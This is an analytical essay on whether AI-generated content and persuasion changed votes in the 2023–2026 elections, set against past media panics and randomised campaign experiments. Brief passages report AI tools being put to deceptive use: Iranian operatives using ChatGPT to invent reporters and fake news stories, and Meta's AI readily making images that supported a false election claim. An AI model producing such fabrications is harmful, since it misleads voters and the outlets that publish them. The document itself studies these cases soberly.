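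A researcher with the list of numbers Kramer's system called could test whether the calls reduced turnout, because New Hampshire's records of who voted are public. The researcher could compare people who were called with similar people who were not. With 10,000 people called and a much larger comparison group, the study could reliably detect a fall in turnout of about one and a half percentage points, but not a much smaller one. The result would also depend on how Kramer chose the numbers.

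The legal consequences are easier to observe. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. Tuquero wrote in December 2024 that Kramer also faced 13 felony charges. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025, after his lawyers argued that the unsanctioned primary was not a real election. The case shows that an AI fake can quickly reach thousands of voters, but it provides no estimate of how much the fake persuaded them.

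### Slovakia and Romania

The Slovak case more plausibly affected votes. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia's legally required pre-election silence had begun, which limited what the media and politicians could say in reply. Robert Fico's party Smer won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%.

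The timing matters because a message has less competition when others are silent. Simon and Altay accept in *Generative AI and elections* that AI content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate, but they see no clear reason why it would do better there than other content. A false recording made by actors could have benefited from the same silence.

Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes. If the recording moved people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, changing which party came first would have taken 74,000 of them, or about one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia. If the people it moved stayed at home or chose a smaller party, the number would double. Even the smaller number would be a large effect for a two-day-old recording, especially as people who believed the worst of Šimečka were probably not going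 to vote for him anyway. Coming first also didn't decide who governed. Fico needed two other parties for a majority, and one of them, Hlas, could have chosen a different partner.

The recording can't easily explain the gap between the result and the exit polls that had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, though some commentators emphasized those polls. Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so anyone who switched because of the recording would normally have reported their new choice. The gap more likely came from who agreed to answer. The recording could help explain a gap between the result and polls taken before it appeared.

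Nobody has established who made the recording, how many undecided voters heard it or how many votes it changed. The evidence is compatible both with no effect and with an effect of about one percentage point. It doesn't support the common claim that Slovakia's election was the first decided by a deepfake.

AI's part in Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election is unclear. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures a few weeks earlier, won the first round on 24 November with 22.9% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the planned run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" in the campaign.

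The intelligence files that Romania's president declassified mostly described activity other than AI persuasion, including some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, coordinated instructions to users, payments to influencers, and cyberattacks on election systems. AI may have helped to run accounts or write comments, and TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI. But recommending videos made by people differs from writing the arguments, and the court gave little detail about which it meant. Officials suspected Russia, while Romanian journalists later found that a campaign paid for by the governing National Liberal Party had ended up helping Georgescu.

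Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off. The covert campaign would have put him in the run-off if it had produced about one in six of his votes and those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. This is more plausible than the equivalent claim about Slovakia, because Georgescu rose so far so quickly and did much of his campaigning on TikTok. But his voters also had other reasons to support him. The authorities barred him from the rerun in May 2025, in which the hard-right candidate George Simion won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. Anger at the annulment may have added to Simion's vote, but a TikTok campaign six months earlier is unlikely to have created most of it.

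A forecaster who had predicted that covert online campaigning would upset a European election could fairly count Romania as a success, but what the authorities have published does not support the same claim for AI persuasion. Romania also shows that authorities can cancel an election because they suspect manipulation, without anyone measuring its effect on votes.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI much more heavily in the 2026 American midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated adverts in the 2024 campaigns. Its September figure for the 2026 cycle was at least $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). To find the 2026 adverts, the group followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers, and had its staff look for AI visuals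 in the adverts they were tracking. It used spending estimates from the advertising firm AdImpact. The reported total rose to $137 million in October (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*), and the final total was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

| Count published | AI adverts found | Spending behind them | Adverts with no AI disclaimer |
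| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 (to 11 October) | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |
| After the vote | | $187 million | |

The final figure is over 3,000 times the one for 2024. Some of the growth may come from more thorough searching, but use clearly increased. The $187 million total is still less than 2% of the $10.8 billion in political advertising that AdImpact projected in 2025 for the midterm cycle.

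The Wesleyan Media Project calls its count an underimate, because it is often impossible to tell whether an advert's makers used AI. Its disclosure rate is probably too high, because the researchers found some of the adverts by searching for disclaimers. Among all AI adverts, the proportion without a disclaimer was probably higher than 70%.

State laws did not always ensure that political adverts disclosed their use of AI. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an advert for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which AI versions of two Democratic politicians chatted in a park. The advert never mentioned AI, although New York law required it to.

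The label "Made with AI" covers very different uses. Some adverts used AI in place of stock footage of a handshake, while others used it to show opponents saying things they had not said. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video released in March by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, in which an AI Talarico called radicalised white men the country's greatest terrorist threat. In June a group aligned with Donald Trump released one that showed Talarico singing in a dress. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, found that such adverts distorted his words and positions. Later his opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an advert in which Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a fabricated monologue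 about God and gender.

Talarico won. Republican candidates and groups had sponsored about 90% of the AI adverts, by Deck's figures, and they lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

The losses can't show that the adverts had no effect. Without the adverts, Paxton might have lost by a percentage point more. They may also have lost him votes, since FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) mentions some evidence that AI adverts are counterproductive. Voters often punish the president's party in midterms, and the candidates differed in many other ways, so his defeat is consistent with adverts that helped him slightly, had no effect or lost him votes.

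Comparing many races would give only limited evidence about the effect of AI adverts, because campaigns chose where to run them, and campaigns spend most where they expect a close result or fear defeat. If candidates with more AI adverts did worse, the reason might only be that candidates who feared losing bought more of them.

Without AI, Paxton's campaign would probably have spent the same money on conventional attack adverts. AI's effect on votes is therefore the difference between the effects of the AI adverts and the conventional ones, plus the effect of whatever the campaign bought with the money it saved on production. That difference could be close to zero even if both kinds of advert worked.

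Foreign operations also used AI, and one tried to reach an audience through real news outlets. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their stories, some of which legitimate outlets published. Simon and Altay argue that AI can improve the quality of content but can hardly make its source more trusted. The Iranian operatives got around this limit by using outlets that readers already trusted. It is unknown how many people read the stories or whether they changed any American voter's mind. OpenAI also has good visibility only into the use of its own products, so it would not detect an operator running a downloaded model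 on private computers.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises research on other uses of AI, presented days before the vote. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, and less often when the question was in Spanish. In a Pew Research Center survey, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. If each asked one such question, even a 5% error rate could mean wrong answers for around a million people. Most of those errors would not have stopped anyone from voting, but some could have.

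No study published by early December 2026 appears to have estimated how many votes AI changed in the midterms. Nearly three weeks after polling day, Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, was still asking whether the adverts had been effective. The spending totals are solid evidence that campaigns used AI in adverts and paid for people to see them, but they don't show whether the adverts worked, because campaigns also spend heavily on things that don't work.

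### From "no effect detected" to "no effect"

An absence of evidence should lower a forecast more when observers would have been more likely to find the effect if it existed. If a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AI moved an election's margin by ten points, and that pollsters and reporters would notice such a shift nine times out of ten, then the probability should fall to (0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.5%, when nobody notices one. If the forecaster also gives a 20% chance to a shift of one point, which observers would notice only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers that probability only to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or about 18%.

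The elections of 2024 are strong evidence against the catastrophes that people like Eric Schmidt and Maria Ressa warned of, but weak evidence about effects of one percentage point or less. In the American presidential election, Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by a total of about 230,000 votes. A switch from Harris to Trump by about 115,000 people, or about 0.7% of voters in those states, would have been enough to account for his victory if they were spread across the states in the right proportions. Counting deepfakes cannot rule out a shift that small. The evidence against it is that few people saw much AI content, much of that content was satire or confirmed what its audience already believed, and some of it favoured Harris.

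Observers are unlikely to notice a one-point effect, mainly because they have no comparison group. Everyone in a country experiences the same campaign, and polls are too imprecise to make up for this. Final polls of American Senate races, for example, have typically missed the margin by several points. A researcher needs to compare voters who received the message with similar voters who did not, ideally chosen at random. A campaign could arrange this by showing the AI version of an advert in some randomly chosen places and a conventional version in others.

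Observers are even less likely to detect AI persuasion in private channels. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Counts of television and online adverts don't include these messages. Experiments find the largest effects in conversations arranged by researchers, and a text exchange is closer to those than an advert is. The best-measured use of AI in 2026 may therefore not have been the most persuasive one.

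Some AI-generated content also goes unnoticed in public, because a speech or fundraising email drafted by a language model carries no visible sign of its origin. For pictures and sound, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested could not identify AI-generated media, even media the chatbots had created themselves. Fewer people may also have been monitoring elections in 2026. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the federal government, the states and technology companies were cooperating less than before. A fall in reported foreign operations could therefore reflect less monitoring.

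The possibility that some content went undetected supports claims of small effects better than claims of large ones. A fake that changes hundreds of thousands of votes must reach many people, and some of them would probably post about it, complain or tell a journalist. Thousands of private messages that each sway a few people could go unnoticed. Anyone who claims that AI secretly swung a large national election has to explain why so few of the many people who saw the messages mentioned them.

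The effects of AI persuasion are also harder to see when an election is lopsided. In Britain in 2024, Labour finished ten points ahead of the Conservatives, so AI could have moved the national margin by two points without changing who governed. Labour's expected win is therefore no evidence about how a shift of that size would affect a tied election.

Finally, the harm may have been smaller than forecast partly because people acted on the warnings. Sixteen American states had passed laws on AI in elections by late 2024, and Meta and OpenAI said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of leading candidates. Schiff told Tuquero he thought the precautions had mattered.

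ChatGPT's refusals are weak evidence that the precautions worked. Many of the requests were probably for jokes, and people it refused could use another tool. PolitiFact found that Meta's AI readily made images that could have supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets. The midterms are a better test because several precautions had failed by then. Most of the AI adverts that researchers found carried no disclaimer, and campaigns openly fabricated their opponents' speech. There was still no sign of a large effect on votes, which makes it less likely that labels and restraint by campaigns prevented one in 2024.

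The midterms provide less evidence about deterring outright fraud. Tuquero notes that nobody repeated the Biden robocall in 2024. Other consultants may have feared a $6 million fine, or they may have thought the trick wasn't worth repeating.

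## Earlier fears about new media and what became of them

People once feared that films, radio and comic books would corrupt or control their audiences. Sceptics about AI and elections often argue that because those fears now look foolish, the fear of AI persuasion probably will too. Simon and Altay make a careful version of this argument when they describe the alarm about AI and elections as part of a recurring "cycle of technology panics". A media panic is a wave of public alarm about a new medium that later research finds out of proportion to the measured harm. Five famous cases fit that definition to very different degrees.

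### Films, radio and comics

In 1928 William Short, head of the Motion Picture Research Council, asked a group of academics how to study films' effects on children. Opinions conflicted and there were few facts, according to *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, one of the resulting volumes. The Payne Fund, a foundation, paid for the research, which involved 19 social scientists and produced 11 published reports, according to Children and Youth in History's *Kissing Rudy Valentino*.

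For that volume, Peterson and Thurstone (1933) measured the attitudes of schoolchildren in small Illinois towns shortly before they saw a film and again the next day. In Geneva, high-school students watched *Son of the Gods*, which portrays Chinese people sympathetically. The statements on the attitude scale ranged from 0.5 (friendliest) to 11.5 (most hostile). Among the 117 students the researchers could retest five months later, the average fell from 6.57 to 5.26 overnight and then rose to 5.76, so 62% of the change remained. *The Birth of a Nation*, a film hostile to Black Americans, made children in another town more prejudiced, and 62% of that change also remained after five months.

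Other films had no effect or a reassuring one. Peterson and Thurstone found that *Hide Out*, about a college bootlegger, did not change children's attitudes to prohibition, and that *Street of Chance*, whose hero is a likeable gambler, made children judge gambling more harshly. In the town of Paxton, the anti-war film *All Quiet on the Western Front* moved children 0.60 steps against war, but eight months later they had moved 0.90 steps back. Peterson and Thurstone could not explain this and suspected that other propaganda had reached the town. They describe no comparison group of Paxton children who had not seen the film, so they could not separate its effect from that of other events in those months. The lasting effects found elsewhere are less certain for the same reason.

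Journalists presented the results with fewer doubts. Kellogg wrote in *Minds Made by the Movies* (1933) that after *The Birth of a Nation* "race prejudice had grown like a weed". A *New York Times* headline that year, reproduced by Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old fears about technology, read "Effect of movies on child found bad". The evidence on sleep was better than the evidence on crime. Boys moved about 26% more in their sleep after an evening at the cinema, and girls 14% more, whereas an evening of window-shopping made no difference. The evidence on crime relied heavily on what young people said about themselves. In one group of truants and boys with behaviour problems, 55% said that gangster films made them want to do what the gangsters did, but boys in trouble had an obvious reason to blame films.

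Better experiments came in the Second World War, when the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested US Army films on soldiers and used comparison groups. The films taught facts but did little to change soldiers' broader attitudes to the war. These results may be compatible with the Payne Fund findings, because the soldiers had already heard a great deal about the war, while Kellogg says that almost no child in the *Birth of a Nation* town had ever seen a Black person. The Payne Fund studies are therefore a poor example of a groundless panic. Critics exaggerated what films did in general, but a film probably could change children's attitudes to people they knew nothing about.

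The evidence for a panic over *The War of the Worlds* is much weaker. On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play, in which fictional news bulletins reported a Martian invasion. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact", according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril supported the story in 1940. He estimated that six million people had listened, 1.7 million of them had taken the play for real news and 70% of those, about 1.2 million, had been scared, according to Origins' *Orson Welles’s “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast*.

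The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow criticised these figures in Slate (2013). Cantril had relied on a poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, following sensational press coverage, and its audience estimate was more than twice as large as any other. He also counted people as having panicked if they said the play had "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" them. His research team asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of treating anyone because of the broadcast. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that night. Only 2% were listening to the play, and none said they were listening to the news.

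Pooley and Socolow conclude that "almost nobody was fooled", a slightly stronger claim than the ratings support. Two per cent of 5,000 is about 100 households, and even if none of them was fooled, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 90,000 people in an audience of three million. But the hospital enquiries and the absence of any confirmed death are good evidence against mass panic. Pooley and Socolow think newspapers inflated the story to discredit radio, which had taken much of their advertising. The Daily Beast reports that A. Brad Schwartz, who wrote a book on the broadcast, doubts this motive because newspaper circulation rose along with radio's popularity.

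The next fear was about comic books. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the New York psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued from case histories of young patients that crime comics corrupted children. The Senate held televised hearings that year, and publishers adopted a code of self-censorship.

Wertham's files stayed closed to almost all researchers until 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, then searched them for letters from librarians and noticed that his notes did not match his book, as she recounts in Boing Boing (2013). University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes several examples. Wertham split the words of 15-year-old Carlisle among what appear to be five boys, and left out Carlisle's remark that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for 13-year-old Dorothy's truancy without mentioning that she belonged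 to a gang, had a reading disability and had never met him. SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes Tilley as writing in 2012 that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

Wertham's case histories would not have proved much even if he had reported them honestly. More than 90% of American children read comics, so nearly every young offender would have been a reader even if comics had no effect. Wertham needed to compare readers with similar children who did not read comics, and there were hardly any. Tilley's discovery discredits his evidence, but it does not show that comics were harmless.

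### Cambridge Analytica and the Russian accounts

In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had bought data harvested from Facebook through a personality quiz app. About 300,000 people had used the app, but it also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Many people came to believe that the company had used psychological profiles to swing the 2016 American election and Britain's referendum on leaving the EU. Much of the evidence that it could do this came from its own advertising, in which it claimed to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans".

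Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the company's computers and spent years examining them. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) said that the boast may have been an exaggeration. Its incomplete list of the company's datasets supports this. No listed dataset covered more than 160 million people, and someone who appeared in all of them would have only about 4,150 data points. The company mostly used standard, freely available software. Its predictions about personality and politics were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and its own staff doubted them. The company played no part in the referendum beyond some early work on membership data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the EU.

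But the ICO investigated how data was handled and did not study how anyone voted. It could not determine whether any particular campaign had used the Facebook data. Some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused interviews. A former member of the parliamentary committee complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was too narrow. It did not address, for example, a Channel 4 News report that Donald Trump's campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting. The US Senate's Intelligence Committee never obtained the company's communications because the British authorities had already seized them. When an MP raised this at a UK Parliament hearing, the Commissioner replied that the Senate committee had not asked her office for them.

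Cambridge Analytica misused personal data, and Facebook paid a £500,000 fine. But the idea that the data gave Cambridge Analytica unusual power over voters lacked support. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that research since then has largely debunked such claims about microtargeting, yet the belief has "found a new lease of life with AI".

The other major fear of 2016 concerned the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts on social media. Facebook told the Senate that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content. Such numbers measure how many people might have seen the content, not how many accepted its message, but many people read them as proof of influence.

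Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the posts of every account those users followed. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

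Users with more exposure did not move towards Trump. The estimated effect on support for him was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Even an effect at the top of that range would not have changed the election result. Hillary Clinton needed to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Trump's largest margin in those states was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. About 21% of American adults used Twitter. If Twitter users made up the same share of Wisconsin's voters and 0.78% of them switched from Clinton to Trump, 0.16% of all voters would have switched, moving the margin by only 0.33 points.

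This is good evidence, but it has gaps. The study did not randomize who saw the posts, so other differences between users could have hidden an effect. Eady and colleagues knew which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones the user read, and they did not study Facebook or the hacking of Democratic emails. They could rule out attitude changes above 0.2 standard deviations on all but one of 18 measures, but that limit is loose, at about six times the effect that Velez and colleagues later found for a covert chatbot. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

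### Why the alarm recurs

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) explains why such episodes resemble one another. She compares psychologists who study new technologies to Sisyphus, who must push a boulder uphill forever because it always rolls back down. She divides the cycle into four stages.

In the first stage, *panic creation*, a technology spreads quickly, people assume it affects everyone in the same way, and they blame it for a social problem that already worries them. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared them to alcoholics.

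In the second stage, *political outsourcing*, politicians take up the cause. Standing up to an industry on behalf of children wins good headlines and is easier than dealing with poverty or inequality. They then ask for a solution from scientists, who have reason to accept because the subject brings funding and attention.

Orben calls the third stage *wheel reinvention*. Funding goes to research on the technology that people are worried about, and no accepted theory applies to several technologies at once, so researchers who turn to video games can't easily use what others learned about radio. They start with a crude question, such as whether video games make children violent, and learn after some years that the answer depends on the child, the content and the reason for playing. By then the public is worried about another technology, and researchers ask the crude question again. Yet the Payne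 Fund researchers were already studying differences by age and sex in the early 1930s.

The last stage is *no progress, then a new panic*. Careful research takes years, and a popular technology spreads faster. By the time the evidence arrives, people have built habits and institutions around the technology, which makes it hard to change. The alarm usually fades because a newer one replaces it, before anyone has settled whether it was justified.

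The cycle fits some of the five episodes better than others. Eady and colleagues published more than six years after the election they studied, the kind of delay Orben describes. But the ratings company surveyed Welles's audience on the night of the broadcast, so late evidence can't explain why that story lasted. The cycle also only partly fits research on AI persuasion. Within about three years of ChatGPT's release, researchers had run randomised experiments on chatbots, borrowing many of their methods from studies of political campaigns.

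Simon and Altay also point to a psychological cause, the third-person effect, which is the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983. Researchers measure it by asking people how much a message would affect them and how much it would affect others. Suppose everyone in a town rates their own susceptibility to political adverts at 2 out of 10 and everybody else's at 5. They can't all be right, because the same people make up both averages. The gap alone doesn't show whether they are overestimating their neighbours or underestimating themselves, but if persuasion is as difficult as Simon and Altay argue, overestimating their neighbours is probably the larger mistake.

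The effect can lead to action even when the message persuades nobody. In one of Davison's examples, from the Second World War, Japanese forces dropped leaflets urging Black American soldiers not to risk their lives in a white man's war. There was no sign that the leaflets had influenced the soldiers, but their white officers withdrew the unit the next day. Similarly, a politician who thinks deepfakes easily fool voters may support a ban without having met anyone who was fooled.

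Protzko and Schooler, in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023), found that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience with it. This would help explain why critics rarely worry about the media of their own childhood. They make no claim about whether any of the technologies are harmful.

### Can past panics supply a base rate?

Many writers claim that early fears about new technologies turned out to be exaggerated. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, states that history has repeatedly shown such fears to be overinflated and then inaccurate once a technology is in wide use. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) more cautiously suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade, as worries about privacy did after portable cameras arrived. But people can stop worrying about a harm because they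 have got used to it, so the fact that a fear faded is weak evidence that it was mistaken.

Estimating a base rate for how often warnings about new media prove right would require a list of warnings compiled without knowing how they turned out, and nobody has such a list. Counting "media panics" can't replace it, because people apply the word "panic" afterwards, to alarms they have decided were excessive. Nobody calls it a panic when someone warns about a broadcaster that then does change votes or incite violence, as some have. The cases people retell are also mostly the embarrassing ones. Pessimists Archive, for example, introduces its page on cinema as "some of our favorite early reactions", and a selection of favorites can't be used to estimate how often such warnings were wrong.

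An invented example shows how much the choice of list matters. Suppose a country heard 40 public warnings about new media over a century, and 10 proved right.

| List a forecaster might use | Warnings | Proved right | Base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A humorous anthology of old fears | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Warnings that reached a front page | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Every warning | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Warnings about political persuasion | 8 | 4 | 50% |
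| A book about experts whom the public ignored | 5 | 5 | 100% |

All five rates come from the same history. The 0% is no evidence of how often warnings come true, because an editor who accepts only failed warnings would get 0% even if nearly every warning had come true. The list of warnings about political persuasion is the most relevant to AI, but it has only eight cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

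Forecasters would also have to agree on what counts as right. If a warning's central claim had to be correct, the five real episodes could reasonably score zero out of five. If being partly right is enough, the score could be two, counting the Payne Fund films and Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data. Comics arguably can't be scored either way, since Wertham's evidence could not settle whether his warning was right. Orben does not use the history as a base rate. She writes that the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do, and that someone will eventually invent a harmful one.

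The best defense of the historical argument is that it still predicts how alarm arises. Orben's cycle, the third-person effect and the findings on familiarity all suggest that a new medium will cause alarm whether or not it is dangerous. If so, alarm is weak evidence of danger, which is useful for a forecaster to know. Suppose a new medium has a 10% chance of being seriously harmful, and public alarm follows 99% of harmful media and 95% of harmless ones. Alarm should then raise the probability of harm only to (0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.95), or 10.4%.

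If people always panic about new media, their panic is also no reason to think a medium is safe, so a sceptic can't use it to dismiss a warning. A forecaster learns more from the evidence offered with the warning. A company's boasts about its own product deserve as little weight now as Cambridge Analytica's did, and a count of people who could have seen a fake has the same weakness as Facebook's figure of 126 million. A randomised experiment on a chatbot has the comparison group that Wertham lacked, so his failure is no reason to distrust it.

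## Randomised experiments on campaigns and political advertising

Since the late 1990s, political scientists have tested campaigning by choosing at random who receives a letter, a visit or an advert. In American general elections, they have usually found that one more message changes few votes, or none that they can detect. Researchers with weaker methods had reached a similar conclusion by the 1940s, that campaigns and mass media usually change few votes or settled attitudes. Political scientists call this finding "minimal effects".

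### The Erie County panel and its critics

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how voters made up their minds during the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. They interviewed the same 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, about once a month from May to November. They also interviewed comparison groups less often, to check whether the repeated interviews were changing people's answers. In *The People's Choice* (1944) they compared each person's position in May with their voting intention in October, and concluded that the campaign had converted 8% to the other side, reinforced an existing choice for 53%, and moved 14% from indecision to the party their background predicted.

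The panel recorded how voters changed during the 1940 campaign, but it could not show how much of that change the campaign caused, because everyone in Erie County lived through the campaign and there was no unexposed group for comparison. Some of the 8% who switched might have done so anyway, and some of the 53% who stayed with their party might have defected if it had not campaigned.

Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) generalised from this and many other studies. He argued that media mostly reinforce what their audiences already think, because people choose what to read, interpret it to fit their views and talk it over with like-minded friends. He made an exception for new issues, on which people have no opinion to defend.

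Later researchers kept most of this but added that media can change what people think about without changing which side they take. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in 1968 and found that the issues they considered most important closely matched the ones the news was covering, a pattern they named agenda-setting. The news could have been following voters' concerns rather than shaping them, so in the 1980s Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder edited television newscasts and showed different versions to different people. Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem came to rate it as more important. They also gave it more weight when they judged the president, an effect called priming. Getting voters to think about crime can therefore help the candidate they trust on that issue without changing anyone's opinion about crime.

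### Forty-nine field experiments

A field experiment is a randomised study in which people encounter the message in conditions close to ordinary life. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing studies, mostly field experiments, with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

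The researchers ran the new studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to the trade unions. It recruited voters by post into online surveys on many subjects, so that few would connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then visited these voters with either a persuasive script or one on an unrelated subject. The two scripts were identical until the recruited voter came to the door, so the researchers could limit the comparison to people who had answered. In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then described the candidates' records on it. Many people expect chatbots to personalise arguments in a similar way.

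Average effects in the existing studies differ greatly by setting. Each figure is the effect on support, in percentage points, among people the campaign reached.

| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
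| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the people it contacts. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

The average in the top row depends heavily on one of Alan Gerber's campaign mail experiments, which estimated an effect of 0.01 points. Its interval is so much narrower than the others that it receives roughly 70% of the weight. Without it, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.3. That is still small and compatible with zero, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is near zero.

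The uncertainty is greater for personal contact. After Kalla and Broockman added their own studies, the average effect of canvassing and phone calls close to a general election was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. At the top of that range, a campaign would win one supporter for every 60 conversations, which could matter in a tight race. For forecasting purposes, "zero" here means that any effect was too small for these studies to detect.

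Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain the result. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, and turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina in 2016.

### Early contact and other exceptions

Kalla and Broockman found two situations in which campaigns seemed to persuade people in general elections. One is when campaigns contact people long before the vote and researchers measure the effect immediately. In four such cases, researchers measured the effect again closer to the election, and in three of those they also tested the same kind of contact late in the campaign.

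| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | |

The effects had mostly disappeared by the second measurement. In Texas, the advertising stopped working within a week. The evidence that late contact fails is weaker, because the effects of early and late contact differ by a statistically significant amount only in Ohio. The mail study's late estimate is 1.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, so mail might have worked about as well in October as it had months before.

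Kalla and Broockman call the effects in the larger set of early studies clearly positive, but the interval for the average effect includes zero unless they exclude one study, by Daron Shaw and colleagues, that tested seven kinds of advertising and mail. Early persuasion is therefore likely but not certain.

The other exception occurs when the candidate is unusual and the campaign works hard to find voters it can persuade. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it, pointing out that the Republican senator did not consistently share their view. Support shifted by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left flyers about the Republican governor, who had backed an unpopular law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. In an experiment, the flyers won over Black voters but put off white voters, so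 the group changed its list of voters to contact.

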